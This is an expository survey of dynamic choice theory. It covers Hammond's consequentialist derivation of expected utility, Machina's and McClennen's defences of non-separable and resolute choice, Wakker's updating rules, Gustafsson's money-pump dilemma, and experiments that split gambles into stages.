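Suppose L is acceptable when the agent simply chooses between L and M. The agent faces that same choice at the decision node, so by consistency in continuation trees, L is acceptable there too. Acceptable behaviour in the whole tree can therefore result in aL + (1−a)N. By consequentialism, that mixture must then be acceptable in every other tree with the same feasible set, including the one in which the agent chooses directly between aL + (1−a)N and aM + (1−a)N.

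The reasoning also works in reverse. If aL + (1−a)N is acceptable in the single-move choice, then by consequentialism acceptable behaviour in the longer tree can lead to it. The agent can get that mixture only by choosing L at the decision node. So L is acceptable at the node, and therefore also in the simple choice between L and M. If L ⪰ M now means that L is acceptable when only L and M are feasible, the result is

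L ⪰ M if and only if aL + (1−a)N ⪰ aM + (1−a)N

which is the independence axiom.

In Raiffa's urn example, L is the sure million, M is the gamble, N is the payment for an orange ball and a is 0.11. When orange pays $1M, the naive risk-weighted agent satisfies consistency in continuation trees but violates consequentialism, because it ends up with L₂ but would choose L₁ over L₂ in a single-move choice. A resolute agent gets L₁ in both the tree and the single-move choice, but it violates consistency in continuation trees because it would gamble if it faced the same choice between L and M without the urn.

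### The sure-thing principle

For the sure-thing principle, Hammond replaces the chance node with an event node, so that the branch depends on an event such as the result of a horse race. If event E occurs, the agent chooses between A and B, and otherwise the agent gets C. From the start, the agent can have either (A if E, C if not E) or (B if E, C if not E).

Suppose A ⪰ᴱ B, which means that A is acceptable when only A and B are feasible and E is known to have occurred. Then A is acceptable at the node, acceptable behaviour in the whole tree can lead to (A on E, C off E), and by consequentialism that act is acceptable in a single-move choice between the two acts. The reverse argument holds as before, because choosing A at the node is the only way to get (A on E, C off E). This gives

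A ⪰ᴱ B if and only if (A on E, C off E) ⪰ (B on E, C off E)

Savage's own version follows. C does not appear on the left-hand side, so replacing C with any D cannot change the ranking on the right.

This argument does not use probabilities, so it also applies to an agent that has none to assign to the horses. Hammond notes that the result excludes many theories that use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, which followed the economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work.

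### Completeness and transitivity

Completeness follows from the definition of a behaviour rule. The rule must accept something when only L and M are feasible, so L ⪰ M or M ⪰ L. Hammond defends this requirement by quoting the economist Kenneth Arrow, "Abstention from a decision cannot exist," and adds that abstaining can count as one of the options. The argument establishes completeness only for behaviour. A person who cannot compare two careers will still end up in one of them, or in neither, but that doesn't show that they judged the outcome at least as good as the alternatives.

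The proof of transitivity needs a tree with two decision nodes and no chance nodes. Let F be a finite set of lotteries that includes L and M. At the first node, the agent can take any member of F other than L and M, or move on to a second node, where it chooses between L and M. The feasible set of this tree is F.

Suppose L is acceptable when F is feasible. The agent can get L only through the second node, where the remaining choice is between L and M, so L must be acceptable there. Hence L ⪰ M. Suppose also that M ⪰ L. Moving to the second node must be acceptable, since it is the only way to get L, and M is acceptable once the agent is there. So M is also acceptable when F is feasible.

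Suppose L ⪰ M and M ⪰ N, and let F contain just these three lotteries. At least one of them is acceptable from F. If N is acceptable, so is M, because M ⪰ N. If M is acceptable, so is L, because L ⪰ M. So L is acceptable from F in every case. Any lottery acceptable from F is at least as good as each other member of F, and therefore L ⪰ N.

Hammond had already published a result of this kind for choice without risk. In 1977 he showed that an individual's choices of a single lasting policy extend to consistent choices in every dynamic problem if and only if the policy choices correspond to an ordering, according to the University of Warwick's list of his papers, *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*.

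Agents with incomplete preferences show what the proof assumes. Suppose the agent that finds several utility functions plausible accepts any option that no other feasible option beats on all of them. It cannot rank a sure $1,000,000 against Raiffa's gamble, and adding a dollar to the sure amount does not change this. At the first node it can take $1,000,001 or move on to a choice between $1,000,000 and the gamble. It may move on, because the gamble is acceptable. At the second node both options are acceptable, so it may end up with $1,000,000, even though it would never accept that amount from a single list that also contained $1,000,001.

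The agent could avoid this by refusing the lower sum because it remembers turning down $1,000,001. This seems sensible, but it violates consistency in continuation trees, because the agent would accept $1,000,000 if the tree had started at the second node. An agent that may consider options it has already passed up can therefore keep its incomplete preferences, but the proof requires agents to ignore those options.

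The premises imply no other properties of the ranking. Any family of rankings with all these properties defines a rule that accepts every move that leaves a best feasible result attainable. Hammond shows by backward induction that this rule satisfies the premises everywhere.

### Adding continuity and subjective probabilities

An agent can satisfy all three premises without maximising expected utility. Hammond gives an example with three consequences, which could be death, nothing and $10. The agent prefers whichever lottery has the lower probability of death, and uses the probability of $10 only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence because mixing two lotteries with a third shrinks all the differences between their probabilities in the same proportion. But no utility function represents it. If $10 has a higher utility than nothing, then $10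 with a small enough chance of death has a higher expected utility than nothing for sure, but this agent never accepts such a trade.

Continuity excludes this ranking. In the 1992 paper, Hammond states it as a condition on behaviour. It applies to a sequence of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance nodes, where those probabilities approach positive limits. A move that is acceptable in every tree from some point on must also be acceptable in the limiting tree. The agent that puts safety first violates this condition. Suppose one option carries a 10% chance of death and otherwise pays nothing, while the other carries a slightly higher chance of death and otherwise pays $10. The agent takes the safer option however small the difference in risk becomes, but switches to the other when the difference disappears. Once continuity is added to the premises, the expected-utility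 formula follows from a theorem that Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved in 1953.

This covers trees with given probabilities. For unknown states, Hammond works with acts that assign a lottery to each state. He assumes that in each state the agent strictly ranks at least three consequences. The premises and continuity then hold exactly when a function v(s, y), which gives a number to each consequence y in each state s, represents the rankings. For an act that gives consequence y with probability λₛ(y) in state s, the value once the agent knows E is

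V = Σ over states s in E of Σ over consequences y of λₛ(y) v(s, y)

This formula does not yet contain subjective probabilities. Suppose an extra dollar adds 5 units of v if the oil prospector's site is dry, 3 if it is wet and 2 if it is soaking. We cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the prospector thinks a dry hole is more likely or cares more about money when the hole is dry.

Hammond therefore adds state independence, under which the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state. It follows that v(s, y) = αₛ + ρₛu(y), with a single utility function u and a positive weight ρₛ for each state. He defines the probability of a state as its share of the total weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the prospector's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If he learns that the site is not dry, the weights of the two remaining states are still 3 and 2, so his probability that it is wet becomes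 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6, which agrees with Bayes' rule.

Many ordinary preferences violate state independence. Some consequences cannot occur in every state, as when one state is a fatal accident. To allow for this, Hammond requires only that a single overall ranking of lotteries agree with the agent's ranking in each state wherever both apply. Even then, if money mattered twice as much to the prospector in a dry state as elsewhere, he could still rank lotteries the same way within each state. Under Hammond's definition, the extra weight he gives to money in the dry state would then count as a higher probability of that state. The theorem shows that the agent acts as if it had these probabilities, but interpreting them as its beliefs requires a further assumption.

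### Branches with probability zero

The derivation of independence fails when a is 0. Both plans then result in N for certain, so the agent has no reason at the start to reject either. If every plan with an acceptable result is itself acceptable, both L and M are acceptable at the node that the agent will never reach. By consistency in continuation trees, both are then acceptable in a simple choice between L and M. Since L and M could be any two lotteries, the agent would be indifferent between all lotteries. A weaker reading of consequentialism would constrain only the results, not the plans that lead to them. This avoids universal indifference, but it does not constrain what the agent does after the impossible branch.

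In 1992, Hammond pruned every branch of probability zero, together with everything that follows it. At event nodes, his form of the sure-thing principle rules out the "null" events that Savage allowed, for which the agent does not care what an act yields. If the agent prefers A to B once it knows that E has occurred, the principle requires it to care about the difference beforehand. All the probabilities in his theorem are therefore positive.

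This matters little for a single agent, because an agent that thinks something impossible can leave it out of the tree. Pruning is harder to accept in game theory, because theorists check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium by asking what would happen if a player departed from it, and such departures have probability zero in equilibrium. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond replaces these zeros with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. The simplest system adds one infinitesimal, ε, to the real numbers, along with all ratios of polynomials in ε.

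In Huntley and Troffaes's small tree, the two plans tie when the agent has no chance of reaching the choice. If the agent reaches it with probability ε instead, the plan to gamble is still worth 1.2, but the plan to take the sure 1 is worth 1.2 − 0.2ε. The difference is too small to outweigh any ordinary difference in value, but it breaks the tie in favour of gambling, which is the better option at the node.

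Game theorists had already extended ordinary probabilities in several ways, such as ranking them in levels. Hammond objects that these extensions do not allow multiplication as freely as real numbers do, so the probabilities at separate chance nodes do not determine the probability of a whole path. Probabilities that can take infinitesimal values do determine it, and the proofs of ordering and independence need almost no change. He adds the condition that infinitesimal differences may rule out moves that are acceptable in the corresponding ordinary tree but may not make other moves acceptable. Together with continuity for ordinary probabilities, this condition leads to a form of expected utility in which successively smaller infinitesimal terms break any remaining ties.

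### Consistency by construction

Hammond's proofs rely heavily on consistency in continuation trees, which he regards as "almost tautological". He explains why in his 2022 paper. At each node, the agent makes a new plan for the rest of the tree. Only the first move of each plan takes effect, because the agent may replace the rest at the next node, so the agent's actual behaviour consists of these first moves. After a white ball, the agent makes the first move of its 9:05 plan, whatever it intended at 8:55. Hammond accepts that successive plans will typically conflict, but he considers this irrelevant because actual behaviour "will be dynamically consistent by construction".

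Lotito distinguishes the usual notion of consistency from one she finds in Hammond's 1982 papers. Under Hammond's notion, no sequence of moves can be inconsistent, because every move belongs to some plan that the agent could still be carrying out. Even someone who starts taking a drug intending to stop, and then continues, counts as consistent.

On this account, the naive agent at the urn is consistent by definition and violates only consequentialism. Consequentialism, the requirement that the tree's shape not affect the results, therefore excludes most alternatives to expected utility.

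However, the construction makes behaviour consistent only if the new plan at each node depends only on the continuation tree. A resolute chooser can also reconsider at 9:05, remember what an orange ball would have paid, and decide differently from someone who faces the same choice without an urn. Hammond allows for this in a parenthesis in the 1992 paper. He says that an earlier recommendation has no force at a later node unless the agent recalls it as an ethically relevant resolution, in which case the consequences should include whether the agent keeps its resolutions. The dispute over separability then becomes a dispute over how to describe consequences.

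### Dividing the premises

Hammond's conditions combine several requirements that a critic may want to accept or reject separately. Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, derived independence and ordering separately and showed that they rest on different requirements. The trees in Hammond's proofs illustrate how the requirements can differ. In the tree for independence, the agent makes one choice after a chance event, so it must ignore a branch that did not occur. The tree for transitivity has no chance events, and the agent must instead ignore an option it turned down. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, define separability as independence from history and from eventualities that the agent can no longer reach, which covers both cases.

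Following Cubitt, Hammond and Horst Zank (2014) use three principles in *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*. They are separability, dynamic consistency and the reduction of sequential choice, under which choosing in several steps must give the same result as choosing in one. At Raiffa's urn, when orange pays $1M, an agent satisfies independence if its choices agree at each of these steps:

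| Choices that must agree | Principle | Who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| $1M or the gamble, with no urn; the same choice after a white ball | Separability | Resolute chooser |
| The choice after a white ball; the plan adopted at 8:55 | Dynamic consistency | Naive chooser |
| The plan adopted at 8:55; a single-move choice between L₁ and L₂ | Reduction | Sophisticated chooser |

The sophisticated chooser violates reduction because it plans to gamble at 8:55 but would choose L₁ if it could do so in one move. So each type of chooser can keep the Allais preferences by giving up one principle.

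Hammond and Zank derive all three principles from consequentialism, which they apply both to whole trees and to continuation trees. Applying it to continuation trees rules out the resolute chooser.

### Must planning and stepwise choice agree?

Isaac Levi and Edward McClennen both objected that Hammond assumes the equivalence between sequential and single-move problems on which his conclusion depends. In *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, Levi (2012) uses a tree in which the agent first chooses between A, which leads to a choice between 1 and 2, and B, which leads to a choice between 3 and 4. A single-move version offers 1, 2, 3 and 4 at once. Hammond's consequentialism requires the same result in both. But at the first stage of the tree, the agent can choose only A or B. Whether it completes a plan such as "A and then 1" depends on what it chooses later.

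Hammond's consequentialism is a stronger claim than the "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that opens his 1988 paper, which is that acts are valued by their consequences. An agent can accept that hypothesis and still distinguish the two problems. If it expects to choose 2 after A, then the consequence of choosing A is 2, and it may value A accordingly.

McClennen made a similar diagnosis in the chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (1990). He had set out four separate conditions on dynamic choice, including dynamic consistency and separability, and he argued that Hammond's explanation and use of a single principle commit Hammond to a closely related framework. For example, Hammond infers from his principle that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard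 Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, McClennen questioned two premises in such arguments, separability and "plan reduction".

In the 1992 paper, Hammond criticises the usual practice of reducing a problem to one choice of strategy, because people can change their minds later, so his reply is not that sequences are really single choices. He objects that the alternatives to expected utility leave the agent at risk of revising its plans even though nothing unforeseen has happened. For example, nothing prevents the car buyer from declining the radio, and he himself thinks he should have declined it.

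The disagreement is about what counts as feasible. Hammond's feasible set includes the result of every plan that the tree permits. A sophisticated chooser regards a plan it would later abandon as unavailable, so it has different options in the urn problem than in the single-move choice between L₁ and L₂. In Hammond's favour, only the agent's own later choice prevents the better plan, and it is odd for an agent to cite its own choices as a limit on what it can do. But this reply does not apply to the resolute chooser, who carries out the better plan and denies only that a node remains the same problem when its past is removed.

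So the objection succeeds against the claim that expected utility follows from valuing acts by their consequences. The theorem is still an argument for expected utility for someone who finds it independently plausible that dividing a problem into stages differently should not matter, either in the whole tree or at any node.

### Enlarging the consequences

An agent with the Allais preferences might try to keep all of Hammond's premises by describing consequences more finely. It could treat a million dollars after a white ball as a different consequence depending on whether an orange ball would have paid a million or nothing. Its choices at the two nodes would then involve different consequences, so they would no longer conflict.

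Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, gives an example of caring about what would have happened. You are determined to walk out of an argument with your friend Barbara. If you believe she would have started shouting had you stayed, you want to slam the door. Otherwise, you would rather leave calmly. If consequences include only what people actually do, there are four: you stay and she shouts, you stay and she doesn't, you slam the door, or you leave calmly. Your preference between the last two depends on what you believe Barbara would have done, which none of the four includes. If consequences also include what she would have done, there are six, and you qualify as a consequentialist.

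The economist Amartya Sen had argued that even a very broad notion of consequences leaves out part of the moral assessment of an act. Hammond replied that one can close any such gap by adding more to the consequences, and conceded that consequentialism then becomes a tautology. The doctrine has content only once the set of consequences is specified, and he wanted the debate to be about what belongs in that set.

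This concession raises a difficulty for the theorem besides tautology. Suppose the set of consequences contains "$1M, when an orange ball would have paid $1M". Under unrestricted domain, the behaviour rule must cover trees that offer this consequence in a simple choice, with no urn and no orange ball, where the description is false. If Hammond keeps these trees, he requires the agent to have a policy for impossible problems. If he removes them, the proof of independence loses a step and no longer rules out the Allais agent's choices, because it compares the choice at the node with the same choice standing alone.

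Another of Perea's results shows how much the range of trees matters. He considers a player in one fixed game whose ranking of strategies depends only on the probabilities of their consequences. For a three-player game where players observe past choices imperfectly, he constructs such a ranking that no utility function on consequences represents. Under some further assumptions, a utility function does exist in games where players observe all past choices, and in two-player games where they remember what they did and knew. Hammond avoids the problem because, for any two lotteries over consequences, there is some tree in which his agent must choose between them.

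A defender of the theorem therefore has to limit what may count as a consequence. Gustafsson's rule, for example, is that two outcomes differ only if it is rational to care about the difference. On this rule, whether the theorem applies to the Allais agent depends on whether the agent may reasonably care about what an orange ball would have paid. Johanna Thoma similarly argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) that an agent's losses in dynamic problems do not show that it is irrational if its attitude to uncertain prospects is part of what it ultimately wants, and not just a means to good outcomes.

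## Letting unrealised branches count: Machina and resolute choice

An agent with the Allais preferences can carry out every plan it makes if it gives up separability. At Raiffa's urn, this means letting the payment for an orange ball affect the choice after a white one. Machina and McClennen both defended this option, Machina with a rule for extending preferences over lotteries to later nodes and McClennen with an account of how an agent sticks to its plans.

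### Machina's rule

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) questions the assumption, made in arguments like Raiffa's, that an agent at a decision node discards the rest of the tree and applies its ranking of lotteries to what remains. Doing so doesn't change an expected-utility maximiser's planned choice, but it can reverse the choice of an agent that violates independence.

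Machina's agent keeps the whole lottery in the comparison. Suppose it had a probability p of reaching the node and would otherwise have received C. At the node, it likes option R at least as well as option S if and only if

V(pR + (1−p)C) ≥ V(pS + (1−p)C)

where V is the function that represented its preferences at the start. After a white ball, the risk-weighted agent therefore repeats its 8:55 comparisons. It takes the sure million if orange would have paid $1M and gambles if orange would have paid nothing, so in both trees it does what it planned.

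The obvious objection is that the orange balls no longer matter once the agent has drawn a white one. Machina replies, in a passage Lotito quotes, that a risk the agent has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which does not make it irrelevant. Lunch has also been consumed by the evening, and it still affects what someone wants for dinner. But lunch does so by leaving a full stomach, whereas an undrawn orange ball leaves only the memory of having run the risk, so Machina's agent has to care about that history for its own sake.

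### The mother's coin toss

Machina's example of a mother and her two children makes this kind of concern look reasonable. She has one indivisible treat and would be equally happy for Abigail or Benjamin to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one of them. These preferences violate independence, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either. She announces that heads means Abigail and tails means Benjamin, and the coin lands heads. Benjamin then points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and he asks her to toss again.

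Under Machina's rule, the mother compares whole lotteries, so she gives the treat to Abigail. Doing so completes a plan that gave each child an even chance, whereas a plan to toss again after heads but give Benjamin the treat after tails would have given him a 75% chance. If only the remaining options counted, Benjamin would be right, because his mother can still give the treat to either child or toss a coin, just as she could at the start. But the same argument would apply after every toss, so she would never hand over the treat.

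The example helps the Allais agent less than it seems to. The mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is arguably a different consequence from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". If the consequences are described this way, she satisfies independence and can give Abigail the treat while looking only forward. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) similarly attributes the mother's firmness to equity and to her dealings with her children, which commit her to the announced plan, rather than to her attitude to risk. An agent alone with an urn has nobody to treat fairly, so it needs some other reason to care about the orange balls.

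### McClennen's resolute choice

In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen compares three things at each node: what the agent originally planned to do there, what it finds acceptable on arrival, and what it would find acceptable if the tree started at that node. If the first and last differ, what the agent accepts on arrival cannot match both, and a resolute agent follows the plan.

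McClennen defends resolute choice on pragmatic grounds, with an example that Lotito works through. An agent can enter a game or decline. If it declines, it has a 34% chance of $2,401 and otherwise gets $1. If it enters, it has a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a second choice, between $2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Comparing the overall lotteries at the start, the agent ranks entering and taking the gamble first, which gives it a 33% chance of $2,500, declining second, and entering and taking the $2,400 last. But if it faced only the second choice, it would take the $2,400.

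| Chooser | What it does | Resulting lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enters, planning to gamble, then takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise $0 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts that it would take the $2,400, and declines | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Enters and gambles | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise $0 |

The three agents rank the lotteries the same way at the start, but only the resolute agent gets its favourite. The naive agent gets a lottery that pays a dollar less than declining would, whether or not the agent reaches the second choice. So resolute choice does better, judged by the agent's own preferences.

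However, this is the agent's judgement at the start. At the second choice, the resolute agent turns down $2,400 that it would accept if the tree began there, and it may end up with nothing. The pragmatic argument gives the agent a reason, before it enters the tree, to want to be resolute, but someone who thinks a rational agent must look only forward will deny that this reason still applies at the second choice. Strotz also suggested that people could not follow such plans without a precommitment device, but Machina and McClennen both argued that an agent can.

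### Does the agent's preference change?

Lotito treats Machina's agent and the resolute agent as the same kind of agent, since they make the same choices. But the two can want different things at the node. After a white ball, Machina's agent prefers the sure million if an orange ball would have paid $1M. It still ranks whole lotteries as it did at 8:55, and it feels no temptation to gamble. Lotito describes the resolute agent as deliberately carrying out its plan even when the plan calls for an option it now likes less. McClennen's formal conditions fit either account, because they concern only which options the agent finds acceptable. Rabinowicz's wise chooser falls between the two, since its preferences adjust to the plan as far as its psychology allows.

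Hammond's example of the addictive drug separates the two views more clearly. A resolute person takes the drug and then stops as planned, even though addiction makes them want to continue. Machina's rule does not explain how they stop, because the person has borne no risk in this tree. The rule carries a fixed ranking of lotteries forward to later nodes, and addiction changes that ranking. Resolute choice therefore covers more cases, but it relies on willpower, which an addict may lack.

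### Decisions on branches that did not occur

Under Machina's rule, the agent holds the unrealised branch fixed. This is simple in the urn example, because drawing an orange ball leads directly to a payment. Wakker asks what the agent should hold fixed when the unrealised branch would have led to another decision.

In Wakker's example, a coin toss determines which of two choices the agent faces. On heads, the agent can take a 50% chance of $112, a 50% chance of $100, or $40 for sure. On tails, it can take a 50% chance of $100 or $40 for sure. Wakker values the six possible plans with a rank-dependent formula, using Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's estimates of how people value money and weight probabilities.

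| Choice on heads | With the $100 gamble on tails | With $40 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| $112 gamble | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| $100 gamble | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| $40 for sure | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The best plan is to take the $112 gamble on heads and the $100 gamble on tails. If the coin lands heads, the usual procedure, which Wakker calls "committed updating", ranks the other two options, the $100 gamble and the sure $40, by assuming that the agent would have followed the best plan on tails. The $100 gamble is then worth 24.2 and the $40 is worth 23.9. But if the $112 gamble were not in the tree, the best plan would be to take the $40 either way, and a resolute agent would take it on heads. So the committed ranking of the $100 gamble and the $40 depends on a third option that is better than both.

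Wakker's alternative, "strategic updating", values each option by the best plan it could belong to:

value of R at the node = the largest V(R, C), over every available choice C on the other branch

The $40 is now worth 25.7 and the $100 gamble 24.2, whether or not the $112 gamble is available. Wakker proves that resolute choice maximises this value at every decision node of every tree, so an agent that values its options this way behaves exactly as a resolute agent does. But to decide what to do on heads, it must also work out what it would have done on tails, which in turn requires considering heads.

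This has an odd consequence when several plans tie for best, as they do for the mother if she makes no announcement before the toss. She can give the treat to Abigail on heads and Benjamin on tails, or the other way round, or toss again in both cases. Each plan gives each child an even chance. So after heads, every option belongs to some best plan, and all the options are equally good. She could give the treat to Benjamin and explain that she would have given it to Abigail on tails. Wakker expects some readers to dismiss such claims about what the agent would have done as "vacuous promises". He thinks they are objecting to resolute choice itself, and he is willing for his result to be read as a criticism of it.

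Sometimes the agent is also wrong about which options the tree contains. Machina discusses these cases as "hidden nodes". Suppose the agent expects the $112 gamble to be available on heads, but the coin lands heads and it is not. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would still have believed that heads offered the $112 gamble, and would have taken the $100 gamble. Wakker agrees that it is reasonable to hold the choice on tails fixed here. The agent should then take the $100 gamble on heads, although it would have taken the $40 if it had known the truth from the start. So a mistaken belief about its options still affects its choice after it discovers the mistake.

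### Where the tree begins

The rule also requires a starting point for the tree, which could in principle include every risk the agent has ever run. According to Wakker, Machina accepts that a complete analysis would include all of them, but suggests that the agent may ignore events from long ago if their influence has faded.

Even a recent event can make a difference. Suppose that at 8:50 a fair coin decides whether an orange ball will pay $1M or nothing. If the risk-weighted agent makes its plan before the toss, its possible plans have these values:

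| Plan after a white ball | Value at 8:50 |
|---|---|
| Take the sure million, whatever orange pays | 0.3080 |
| Gamble, whatever orange pays | 0.3070 |
| Take the sure million in one case and gamble in the other | 0.3050 |

A resolute agent whose tree starts at 8:50 plans to take the sure million in both cases. If the coin then sets the orange payment at nothing and a white ball is drawn, the agent takes the sure million. If its tree started at 8:55, it would gamble instead. Its ranking of lotteries and everything that can still happen are the same with either tree, so the choice depends entirely on whether the agent counts a coin toss from 15 minutes earlier.

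An agent might avoid this arbitrariness by starting the tree as early as possible, but then much of its departure from expected utility may disappear. Suppose a fair coin toss gains 2 units of utility or loses 1. The risk-weighted agent values it at −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25 and declines. If it expects 100 such tosses and evaluates them as a single lottery, accepting them all is worth about 41.5, because the gains and losses largely cancel. An agent that makes one plan for its whole life will therefore accept many favourable gambles it would refuse one at a time. It can still be cautious about rare gambles with very large stakes and about risks that tend to go wrong together.

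Kim Border and Uzi Segal found a related effect in 1994. Suppose the unrealised branches stay fixed while the initial probability of reaching the present node shrinks towards zero. If the agent's ranking of lotteries is smooth enough, its preferences at the node approach those of an expected-utility maximiser, because all its remaining options produce almost the same overall lottery and a smooth function is nearly linear over such a small range. Wakker shows that this need not happen when the unrealised branches contain decisions. The agent may then have preferences that no expected-utility ranking approximates. For example, it may find both X and Z acceptable, because each belongs to a different best plan, but reject an even mixture of X and Z with an extra dollar added.

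A resolute agent may also have the burden of remembering what might have happened, which an expected-utility maximiser can forget. Briggs argues that risk-weighted agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak replies that this does not make them irrational, but accepts that the criticism shows some disadvantages of her theory.

### Gustafsson's dilemma

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks what a resolute agent wants when it reaches the node where its plan and its original inclination differ. Most of his objections concern one of two possible answers.

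The agent may follow the plan even though it still prefers to deviate. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the agent's preference at that moment should already take account of everything it cares about. A defender can reply that following the plan gives the agent something better than it would have had without a plan. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason when the agent adopted the plan, but at the node the alternative is to deviate, which the agent prefers.

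Adopting the plan might instead change the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants to deviate. In that case, Gustafsson says, the agent escapes the money pump only by giving up the preferences that exposed it, which suggests that there was something wrong with them. He adds that changing one's preferences is an option that the original tree did not contain. If we add it, we can also attach a cost high enough that the agent will not use it. He makes the same objection to agents that lose the ability to deviate once they adopt a plan.

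Gustafsson also considers an agent that cares about sticking to its plans and counts doing so among the consequences of its choices. He objects that having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it if the original reasons for it no longer apply. A weaker kind of resoluteness, in which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to, avoids these objections. It can protect agents with incomplete preferences, but it does not help in the urn case, because there the agent strictly prefers the gamble when it considers the choice in isolation.

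Machina's agent seems to escape both sides of the dilemma. After a white ball, it prefers the sure million, so it does not act against its preference. Nor has it revised anything, because it ranks whole lotteries as it did at 8:55. Gustafsson can still object that its preference responds to branches it can no longer reach, as if it cared about sunk costs. But this objection assumes separability, which Machina denies. *On Money-Pump Arguments* makes the same criticism of Gustafsson's whole case against resolute choice. The criticism seems right about Machina's agent, but not about an agent that follows its plan while preferring to deviate. Someone who rejects separability can still think it irrational to act against an all-things-considered preference.

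Escaping money pumps does not show that the agent's preferences are reasonable, either. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz considers resolute choice as an alternative to backward induction and accepts that a resolute chooser cannot be exploited. But resolute choice also protects the job candidate whose preferences among three posts are cyclic, since she can resolve to turn down every offer and keep her professorship. A defender of the Allais preferences therefore needs another reason to think them better than cyclic ones.

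### Deciding in advance and deciding on arrival

The philosopher Brian Weatherson defends what he calls the Single Choice Principle, which applies to problems in which the agent makes only one real choice. It says that if it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching a certain point, then X must be rational when the agent gets there. Weatherson treats "What should I do if the ball is white?" and "The ball is white, so what should I do?" as the same question. He argues that the principle forces the function r in Buchak's theory to be linear, which reduces the theory to expected utility.

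The urn case contains only one choice, so the principle applies. The naive agent violates it by planning to take the sure million and then gambling. Machina's agent gives the same answer at 8:55 and at 9:05. Weatherson's argument excludes this agent too only if the answer at 9:05 must be the one the agent would give if there had never been any orange balls. Defenders of resolute choice reject that requirement. In their view, the question at 8:55 is about a whole lottery and the question in the fresh tree is about one part of it, so the two answers may differ. Weatherson accepts that violating his principle leads to no money pump or sure loss, and alleges only an inconsistency.

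A decision theory can create conflicts between planning and acting for reasons other than rejecting independence. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the requirement that if an agent can rationally choose a plan, it can also rationally carry out each step. He finds that an attractive version of causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would cause, violates this requirement in a case where someone has predicted the agent's choice.

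### Does giving up independence this way have a cost?

The 2026 online exchange about sophisticated choosers and money pumps began with an essay defending resolute choice. Its author argued that an agent can avoid exploitation without accepting all of Hammond's premises, as long as it carries out the best plan for the whole tree. The author acknowledged that some of the agent's choices will look wrong to someone who considers only what can still happen, and added that the same is true of anyone who keeps a promise that has become inconvenient.

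One critic replied that the essay had not dealt with Gustafsson's dilemma. The comparison with promises does not resolve it, because people who keep promises usually care about the other party or about being trustworthy. Another critic agreed that an agent can reject separability without being exploited, but saw no good argument for doing so, since agents that satisfy independence also stick to their plans. A third disliked needing a special moment when the agent fixes its strategy, which is the difficulty about where the tree begins.

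The essay illustrates what an agent gains by rejecting separability with cases where the rest of a lottery seems to matter. If the common part of two lotteries pays €10 million, it acts as a safety net, and a person can take more risk with the other part. If it pays €5, they should be more careful. This example is weak because the common part pays out only when the risky part does not, so someone who reaches the risky choice and loses never receives the €10 million. The essay also defends the Allais choices on the grounds that giving up a certain million differs from giving up a small chance of one. This describes the preference accurately but does not explain why the certainty should still matter after a white ball is drawn.

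The essay also cited an investor who maximises the long-run growth of their wealth and changes their betting rule when the environment changes. Several readers answered that an investor whose gains and losses compound maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and so satisfies independence. The betting rule changes because the available bets change, while the investor's ranking of final outcomes stays the same. In a later essay, the author accepted that this rule is a form of expected utility maximisation within any one fixed environment, but maintained that a single utility function need not cover every environment.

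The later essay also gave a more cautious account of resolute choice. It described committing to a plan in advance as protection against one particular failure, and noted as one drawback that a person must follow the plan even if they later wish to revise it.

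## What people do when a choice is split into stages

Separability, dynamic consistency and the reduction of sequential choice together imply independence, which people violate when they make the Allais choices. Starmer (2000) infers in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* that such people must violate at least one of these three principles when they face choices in stages. Economists have tried to find out which by presenting the same gamble in several forms.

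### One gamble in four versions

Much of this work uses the common ratio effect, another pattern Allais discovered. Many people prefer £8 for sure to an 80% chance of £14, but prefer a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose the same way in both. Two further versions lie between these pairs.

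| Version | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Single choice | Chooses between a 25% chance of £8 and a 20% chance of £14 |
| Plan | Decides, before a draw that ends the game three times in four, whether to take £8 or an 80% chance of £14 if the game continues |
| Choice after the draw | Survives the same draw, then chooses between £8 and the 80% chance of £14 |
| No draw | Chooses between £8 and the 80% chance of £14 from the start |

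Each version differs from the next in one respect. The single choice and the plan offer the same overall chances, so different answers violate reduction. The plan and the choice after the draw differ only in when the person decides, so different answers violate dynamic consistency. The last two differ only in whether there was an earlier risk, and separability requires the person to ignore that risk. Anyone who answers the first and last versions differently must change their answer in at least one of these steps.

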